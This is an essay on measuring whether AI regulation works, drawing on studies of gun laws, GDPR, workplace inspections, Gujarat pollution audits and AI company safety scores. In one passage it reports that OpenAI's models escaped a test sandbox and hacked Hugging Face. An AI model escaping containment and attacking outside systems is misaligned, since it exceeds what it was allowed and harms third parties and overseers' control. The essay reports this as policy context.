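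Cigarette sales are a surrogate outcome for disease, the harm that matters, which may appear decades later. Researchers can accept this surrogate because they know a great deal about how smoking causes disease. Nobody knows as much about how a published safety framework affects the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Australia's gun buyback

Chapman's team had found that Australian deaths without guns began to fall at about the same time as gun deaths, which suggested that something besides the gun law was reducing deaths. Comparing Australia with other countries can test whether that cause was international. Bartos and colleagues compared it with a synthetic Australia drawn from 28 countries, using yearly death rates from 1967 to 2007. After the buyback, Australia's homicide rate fell significantly relative to the synthetic country's, but its suicide rate did not. *Synthetic Control Methodology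 for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews this study and 16 others on gun policy.

Bartos's team also ran the analysis on road deaths, which a gun buyback should not affect, and found no change. Better emergency medicine would probably have saved crash victims as well as shooting victims, so this result makes better medicine a less likely explanation for the fall in homicide. The result can't rule out a cause specific to violence in Australia, such as a change in policing.

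The study has other weaknesses. It matched Australia to other countries on past death rates alone, because too many countries lacked data on income, age and similar factors. It also kept countries with their own buybacks in the donor pool, which may have made the estimated effect too small. The researchers attribute the lack of an effect on suicide to the buyback covering only military-style rifles and shotguns. That explanation is incomplete, because the same limit applied to the guns available for homicide.

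This kind of evidence is much stronger when introducing a rule and repealing it have opposite effects. In a study by McCourt and colleagues that the review covers, gun homicides fell by 28% relative to the synthetic state after Connecticut began requiring permits to buy guns in 1995, and rose by 47% after Missouri dropped its permit law in 2007. Explaining both results by chance would require two coincidences in opposite directions. If Congress overrode California's SB 53, researchers could look for a similar reversal in how much developers disclose.

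Laws requiring background checks on gun buyers had less consistent results. The number of checks rose after Delaware's law but not after those in Washington and Colorado, where people rallied against compliance or law enforcement officials refused to enforce the rules. A comparison between places measures the law as people carried it out, so a finding of no effect may mean that the idea was bad or that people didn't follow the law.

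### How many places are enough

The number of comparison places, or donors, limits how strong the evidence from a placebo test can be. With n donors, the treated place would rank first by chance with a probability of 1/(n + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. That minimum was 1/39, or 2.6%, for California with 38 donors, and 1/29, or 3.4%, for Australia with 28. With only five donors, it is 1/6, or 17%, even if the rule had an enormous effect. Reaching the conventional 5% threshold takes at least 19 donors.

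The number of donors also limits the likelihood ratio. A place with an effective rule is at most certain to rank first, while a place with a useless rule ranks first one time in six when there are five donors. Ranking first is therefore at most six times as probable if the rule works. Someone who was 50% confident that the rule works could become at most 86% confident after seeing that result. The size of the gap might justify more confidence than its rank, but only if the researcher makes an assumption about how large such gaps usually are, and a handful of places is a poor basis for one.

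### Studies of digital rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and enforced since May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 venture capital deals by Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman. After enforcement began, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. They found no significant fall in deals by European investors, and the drop in American-led deals shrank over time.

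The fall in investment was steepest for companies that rely on data, as we would expect if the GDPR caused it. But some of the money that left Europe may have gone to American start-ups, which are the comparison group. Every deal that moved would then count twice in the relative fall, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. The American market is much larger, so this probably distorts the result only a little.

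*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares patent filings in privacy technology in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR, filings grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, a proxy for quality, filings grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. The GDPR therefore looks either bad or good for European privacy technology, depending on which patents one counts.

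They also studied the AI Act, treating its proposal in April 2021 as the start. EU patent filings for core AI technology in 2021 were 98% above their average for the previous five years. The increase was 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world, so the EU appears to have gained 19 percentage points relative to the United States and lost 4 relative to the rest of the world. Their synthetic EU, in which the United States has half the weight, had slightly fewer AI patents than the real one. But the EU ranked only seventh of twelve in the placebo tests, a p-value of 0.58. With eleven donors, the lowest possible p-value was 0.08.

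Tomić and Dragičević conclude that EU regulation did not suppress innovation, partly because patenting never fell in absolute terms. This compares patenting before and after regulation, but patenting can rise and still be lower than it would have been without regulation. Their AI Act results cover a single year, when the law was only a proposal, so they are compatible with a harm, a benefit or no effect.

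*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) also looked for effects of the announcement, this time on medical devices that use AI. It found no sustained, significant change in device approvals, patent filings or venture funding over six years of data, although one dataset showed a difference in averages between EU and other countries. This is some evidence against an immediate collapse, but it can't show the Act's effects now that parts of it are binding.

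Delayed products are a more direct measure of a rule's burden. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

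GovAI thinks the gap between Britain and the EU is more likely to come from how regulators applied data protection law than from the AI Act. The two have similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. A comparison that looks only at the text of the laws could miss this difference and attribute the gap to the AI Act.

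#### Restrictions on ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts, trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on preprints (papers posted before formal review). By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access.

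In both groups, the classifier wrongly flagged only 2% to 4% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, so errors of that kind can't explain the gap. The gap also appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot was released to the general public. Scientists could buy approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers.

Use might have been even higher without the restrictions, so high use does not prove that they had no effect. Bao and colleagues therefore compared restricted countries with other Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as South Korea, whose scientists also have good reason to want help with their English. Use was about 2 percentage points higher in the restricted countries over the full period, though the difference was not significant in the first ten weeks.

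This is good evidence that many people got around the restrictions, but weaker evidence that the restrictions had no effect at all. They began when ChatGPT launched, so there was no earlier period of free access in which to check for parallel trends. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, which makes this close to a study of one treated place, however many abstracts it includes. Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than Korean scientists did. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around a block.

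Italy's ban on ChatGPT is in some ways a better test, because the same people lost access on March 31, 2023, and regained it on April 28, while other Europeans kept it throughout. Researchers could compare daily use or working speed in Italy and its neighbours before, during and after the ban. Four weeks is too short to affect slower outcomes, such as how much research Italians publish.

### Why frontier AI is a hard case

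Synthetic control assumes that a rule in one place doesn't affect the places used for comparison. Abadie and colleagues worried that anti-smoking attitudes had spread from California to other states, or that tobacco companies had moved advertising money from those states into California. Either would have reduced smoking in the comparison states and made California's anti-smoking programme look less effective than it was. They judged these problems to be minor for cigarettes.

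For frontier AI, spillovers into places without the rule could be overwhelming. In GovAI's data, 89% of releases reached the EU without delay, and people in Texas use the same models as people in California. If SB 53 led a company to make its model safer, Texans would benefit as much as Californians. A comparison of the two states would show no effect, even if the real effect was large.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the term "Sacramento Effect" for the way California's rules change what companies do elsewhere because its market is so large. Cato sees this as a problem for smaller states, which get rules they didn't choose, while supporters of SB 53 may see it as the law's main strength. In either case, it makes the law's effect harder to measure by comparing California with other states, because companies may change what they do in those states too.

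AI laws also spread from state to state. Bhargava's *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports preliminary results in which a state was significantly more likely to pass AI legislation if its neighbours had done so. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) predicts that state laws will converge over the next few years. As they converge, the donor pool shrinks, and the states left in it are increasingly the ones least like California.

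Spillovers can also make a rule look better than it is. If a strict country's rule drove a reckless developer to a country with laxer rules, danger would fall in the first country and rise in the second. A difference-in-differences comparison would show a large benefit even though the world was no safer.

Evaluators could compare companies instead of places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes studying India's new data protection law partly by comparing firms just above and just below the threshold for stricter duties. SB 53's revenue threshold could be used the same way, but too few companies train frontier models to provide a useful number on each side. The paper also proposes a comparison with firms that had the new technology but not the regulation. For American AI laws, Chinese developers are the closest match, but they are subject to Chinese rules and constrained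 by American chip controls.

Timing is another problem, because companies often act before a law binds them. If a developer improves its safeguards a year early, the improvement falls in the "before" period and the law appears to have had no effect. Abadie and colleagues advise starting the "after" period at the first moment when the outcome could have responded. For the AI Act, that could be its proposal in 2021, its adoption in 2024, the start of the rules on general-purpose models in 2025 or their enforcement in 2026, so an analyst still has some freedom to choose the date.

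Tomić and Dragičević think companies respond to signals of coming regulation. In their data, privacy patents rose in step with the cumulative number of EU policy documents on privacy, and adding the GDPR itself barely improved the prediction of patent numbers. This is consistent with companies acting early, but a cumulative count can only rise, so it will tend to correlate with anything else that grows over time.

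Some leading developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 and may have written them because they expected regulation. If so, a comparison starting in 2026 would miss the effect of that expectation. Researchers would need to know why each company acted, which they can't learn by comparing states.

Catastrophes can also cross borders. Someone could use a model trained in an unregulated country to help make a pathogen that kills people in a regulated one. Deaths counted by place would therefore be weak evidence about that place's rules. Counting incidents by developer would be better, but there are so few developers that the placebo test would have the same limit.

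### Why costs are easier to find than benefits

The drawbacks of AI rules are frequent and appear early, while the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are rare and may come late. Investors make thousands of deals a year, and the four companies in GovAI's study released about 47 models a year, so researchers can detect a change in either number within a year or two.

A rule might delay one release in ten and halve a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. It would then save an average of $500 million a year, which may be far more than the delays cost. Yet the chance that it prevents a disaster over two years is only about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, researchers would find the delays but no reduction in disasters.

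Critics of regulation can reply that many of the losses it causes are hidden too. To them, the GDPR study's $1.6 billion a year already looks like too much for an unproven benefit, and Cato argues that the largest long-run loss from AI rules is the products and discoveries that never appear. There is no record of a medicine that an AI tool would have helped to find. On this view, the published studies understate the losses, and governments should not impose a measurable burden for a benefit they can't demonstrate.

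Defenders looking at the same studies argue that any rule against rare disasters will produce evidence of costs before evidence of benefits, whether it is excellent or useless, so the lack of measured benefits is no reason to think it failed. They can add that the measured costs of AI rules have been small or uncertain so far. Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation. That figure calls for caution because it rests on a general index of product-market rules, and because the shares they assign to all causes add up to more than 150%.

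The defenders are right that a lack of measured benefits is weak evidence against a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, but for the same reason they can't cite these studies as evidence that the rule works. The critics have a stronger case when a rule is supposed to prevent common harms. The EU's rules are also meant to prevent manipulation and rights violations, which may happen often enough to measure. If good comparisons found costs but no reduction in those harms after several years, that would be real evidence that this part of the law had failed.

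## Experiments on inspection and auditing

Comparisons between places can mislead because places that adopt a rule differ from those that don't, and researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. Random assignment solves this problem. If a lottery decides who gets the rule and both groups are large, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so any later difference too large to be luck is the rule's effect.

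Random assignment can change a study's conclusion, as a Kenyan example in Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), *Randomizing Law*, shows. When researchers studied schools that already had flip charts, the charts seemed to raise pupils' test scores, even in a difference-in-differences comparison. When a lottery decided which schools got them, the charts had no effect. Schools that had acquired charts themselves presumably differed in other ways that helped their pupils. AI developers that volunteer for audits may likewise be more careful than the rest.

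A legislature could hardly test a law against AI catastrophe with a randomised experiment. Exempting a random half of developers would expose the public to the danger the law is meant to prevent, and catastrophes would still be too rare to compare the two groups. Enforcement is much easier to randomise. Inspectors can't check everything, and a lottery is a fair way to choose what they check. The things they look for, such as false reports, are also common enough to count.

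### Workplace inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this random selection to study whether inspections prevent injuries.

Ordinary inspections are poor evidence of whether inspecting workplaces reduces injuries, as Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress. Many follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Injuries also usually fall after a sudden rise, even without an inspection (regression to the mean), so inspections can get credit for the drop. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise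 after an inspection even if no more people get hurt. The researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims instead.

One study compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales, though their sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

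This was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the inspected firms and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The Department of Labor's review of the study therefore classes it as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme in which they knew which workplaces a lottery had chosen. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, across 13,251 workplaces, being chosen reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over about four years (p = 0.07, just short of the usual threshold). Only 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and 24% of the others were inspected within three years anyway, so the effect of an actual inspection was probably larger. The trial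 also relied on OSHA's injury data, so better record-keeping after an inspection may have hidden some of the benefit. Even so, the much smaller effect is a reason to doubt that the California figure would hold elsewhere. A small effect may still be worthwhile, since each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury.

Neither study measured deterrence. Firms that were not inspected knew they might be inspected later. If that made them more careful, comparing them with inspected firms understates the inspection programme's effect.

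### Polluting plants in Gujarat

Under Illinois's AI law, developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this incentive matters in pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have had to hire a certified auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification, and no audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

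The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning. The researchers called these repeat readings "backchecks".
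4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also backchecked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had put 93% of those plants within the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the backchecks were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of backchecks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors' figures for particles still clustered below the limit, though much less than before.

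#### Why the auditors became more honest

The experiment tested all four changes together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. The researchers did find some evidence about the individual mechanisms.

Under random assignment and central payment, a plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or reward a lenient one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore can't have come from better auditors joining the new system. It also can't have come from higher fees giving firms more resources, since the firms could have used those resources at all their plants.

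Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing figures. Combined with backchecks, it gave them more to lose if the regulator caught them. There is tentative evidence that backchecks also had an effect of their own. Once backchecks began at plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately at those plants if one of their clients had recently been checked.

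Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Plants under the old system had no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also explain the jump.

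#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest audits changed behaviour only where plants expected serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

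The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### California's auditor laws

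On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 requires the state to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" and to set the criteria for doing so by January 1, 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, and anyone conducting AI audits from 2029 must be on it. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Newsom also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, due in November.

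SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and it doesn't stop the company from choosing the auditor. Gujarat's old system was similar, and its auditors also needed certification and could lose it. Banning payment by result removes the most direct incentive to lie, but an auditor may still want to be hired again.

There are reasons to expect better from AI auditors. If there are only a few, each will have a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this encourages honesty, but add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without oversight. Developers may also want a credible audit because SB 813 makes audits "relevant to, but not conclusive of" lawsuits over harm. Illinois's mandatory audits would be more useful for an experiment, though, because developers can't opt out of them.

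A state could test random assignment by picking auditors at random from its approved list for half the companies and letting the rest choose their own. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would at a frontier developer.

Regulators could also have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests in each audit, such as attempts to get a model to help with a pathogen. To learn whether expecting a check makes auditors more accurate, they could tell auditors that only certain randomly chosen tests might be repeated, then secretly repeat some of the others too. This would work best for tests with a fixed procedure, run on the same version of a model. Two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, because instruments can't measure danger the way they measure pollution.

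Regulators could also randomize when they inspect. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run cleaner that day. AI developers could not prepare for random, unannounced inspections, and researchers could compare each company's security logs or testing records from the weeks before and after a visit.

### Randomising the law itself

Abramowicz and colleagues want governments to go further and test laws and regulations in randomised trials. An agency proposing a rule would have to present results from such a trial or explain why it had none. A legislature could also agree in advance that a trial's outcome would decide whether a law took effect. They think this would help opponents compromise, because each side expects the evidence to favour it. People who think AI audits reduce risk and people who think audits are useless paperwork could both accept a trial on those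 terms, if they agreed on what to measure.

Many people find it unfair for the law to treat similar people differently. The legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg pointed out that equal protection normally requires a relevant difference between the people treated differently. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised "checkerboard" laws, such as a ban on abortion only for women born in even years, because no consistent principle could justify both halves. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that in an experiment one principle, the need to learn, justifies treating both groups as the law does. A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), ruling that states may try a policy on some people before applying it to everyone.

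Another objection is that participants would not have consented, as medical trials require. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that a government entitled to impose a rule on everyone may impose it on a random few. They accept that a trial is wrong when the answer is already clear, as with parachutes. Someone convinced that a safeguard prevents catastrophes will object to withholding it from half the developers for the same reason. These objections are much weaker for experiments on auditing, because every developer would still have the same duties and only the method of checking would vary.

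### Ten developers

The bigger obstacle is the small number of frontier developers. Suppose there are ten, and a lottery puts five under a new auditing system. There are 252 ways to choose five companies from ten. If all five under the new system then had more accurate audits than all of the others, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%. A tiny experiment can therefore detect an enormous effect, but it will usually miss an ordinary one. With n companies in each group, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly:

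(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

With five companies in each group, an experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 2 standard deviations or more. The fall in pollution in Gujarat was about a tenth of that, and detecting an effect that small with one measurement per company would take about 350 companies in each group.

Taking many measurements from each developer helps less than it seems to, because results from the same developer tend to be alike. Forty test results from each of ten developers contain about as much information as 82 independent results (400 / (1 + 39 × 0.1)) if the correlation between results from the same developer is 0.1. Randomising which tests are checked within each audit largely avoids this problem, but auditors who expect checks on some tests may become more careful with all of them, which would hide the effect of the checks.

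Companies in a trial might also change their behaviour or misreport data to affect later policy. Abramowicz and colleagues warn of this, though they worry less when many businesses take part. With only ten companies, each would know that its results could help decide the law.

Regulators could get larger samples by experimenting on audits of ordinary AI products, since SB 813 isn't limited to frontier models. Applying the results to frontier developers would assume that their auditors respond to the same incentives. That is plausible, but a frontier developer can offer an auditor far more business than a textile plant can.

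No experiment of this kind could show an effect on catastrophes. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing one, and the new auditing halves that chance for five. Over ten years, we would expect 0.05 catastrophes from the five developers under the old system and 0.025 from the five under the new one. There is a 93% chance that neither group would have any. An experiment could show that auditors reported more honestly or that developers fixed more flaws, but researchers would need other evidence to estimate how much that lowered the risk of catastrophe.

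## Whether companies did what they promised or were told to do

Even without an experiment, researchers can check whether companies keep their promises and obey the law. Companies can change their behaviour within months, and much of the evidence is public. Several groups now grade AI companies this way. Their scores are good evidence of what companies disclose, but weaker evidence of what they do. A score alone also can't show that a rule made any difference.

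### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how many the companies had kept by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements, which affected about a quarter of the 480 scores.

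The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-made content was 92%, but half the companies met those indicators automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway.

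The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later scored an average of 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect. The study scored each company only once, after it had signed, so it can't be used to measure how much any of them changed.

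### Safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve did so and names six that did not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so those can't be credited to the pledge. But several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in February 2025, the month of the agreed deadline. That timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge led them to publish, though it doesn't show whether they changed their practices.

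Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company states the most risk it will accept. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score a little over 50%, so most could promise much more.

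These grades measure promises, and companies don't always keep them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish such results. A company with a vague framework may also be more careful than its framework suggests. Companies outside the leading five got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

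The rankings also depend on what the graders measure. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another ratings project, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI grades only the frameworks, but other raters also count things like safety research. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Changes over time

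Repeated scores can show whether companies are improving, but only if the measure stays the same. Researchers at Stanford University have scored developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the best of ten companies scored 54 in the first edition. The eight developers included in both 2023 and 2024 all improved, by an average of 19 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

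Part of that fall came from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to meet, and scored four companies for the first time. The 2024 rise is also hard to interpret because the reports developers prepared for that edition included information they had not published before. To measure the real change, researchers would have to score the same companies on both the old and new indicators.

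The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades cover six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Eight of the companies also appeared in the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

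| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. The drops for the top three are too small to mean much, since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI and DeepSeek lost about half their points, and their grades also fell in areas where the indicators had not changed. Some of xAI's drop may reflect less disclosure, because it didn't answer the institute's survey this time.

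Critics could object that the index partly measures agreement with the institute. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Someone who thinks such a ban would be harmful wouldn't count endorsing it as a safety practice. But this indicator is one of 37, so it can't explain much of the ranking.

### Promises withdrawn

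The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause even if nobody else did, but it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Although it had withdrawn one of its most important promises, its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, and the reviewers judged its framework the most detailed.

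Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the report as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement. In the companies' defence, a developer that stopped alone might lose the lead to a less careful rival.

Anthropic changed its policy almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law didn't prevent the change. It lets a large developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is some evidence that a legal duty wouldn't keep leading companies from cutting back on their promises, at least where those promises go beyond the legal minimum.

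### Compliance with SB 53 and the European code

Anyone can check that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by June 2026. It is much harder to check whether the companies follow them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the news site Mission Local reported.

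The hearing followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the official is right, OpenAI could have obeyed the reporting rule without reporting the hack. California's attorney general is investigating.

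In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which are hard to violate. The law may encourage such wording, since a company that makes fewer firm promises can be fined for breaking fewer of them. Anthropic now publishes a compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic's more ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

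Outsiders know even less about compliance with the European code of practice. Companies that sign it must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs. Mistral, a French developer, signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026. It may have broken its promise or sent a framework only to the AI Office, or the code's safety chapter may not apply to its models. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, which isn't a breach because companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. If it published what signatories did before and after that date, researchers could estimate how much the threat of fines changed their behavior.

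### New York's hiring law

New York City has enforced an AI disclosure rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with certain software must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit results from 18 and notices from 13. The roughly 95% of employers without audit results were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other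 considerations. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of software meets the test, and don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

If an employer has posted no notice, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such software, has judged that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The audits that employers did post may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that the software's selection rate for each group was more than 80% of the rate for the group it selected most often. American regulators often treat a lower ratio as a sign of discrimination. An employer with a worse result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its software and post no audit, so the posted audits are weak evidence of how much bias there is across the city.

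The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that New York City's enforcement was weak. The responsible department relied on complaints and received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies, so the number of recorded violations depended mostly on how thoroughly the reviewers checked.

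The law may still have had an effect. Some employers may have dropped biased software, or given human recruiters more say in hiring so that the law would no longer apply. Neither change would result in a notice on a website. The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring a short explanation from employers that use hiring software but consider themselves exempt.

### Three ways to read a high score

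Suppose a developer scores 90% on a careful index of safety practices a year after a law takes effect. The law may have changed the developer's behaviour, the developer may have done the same things without the law, or it may have learned how to score well on the index.

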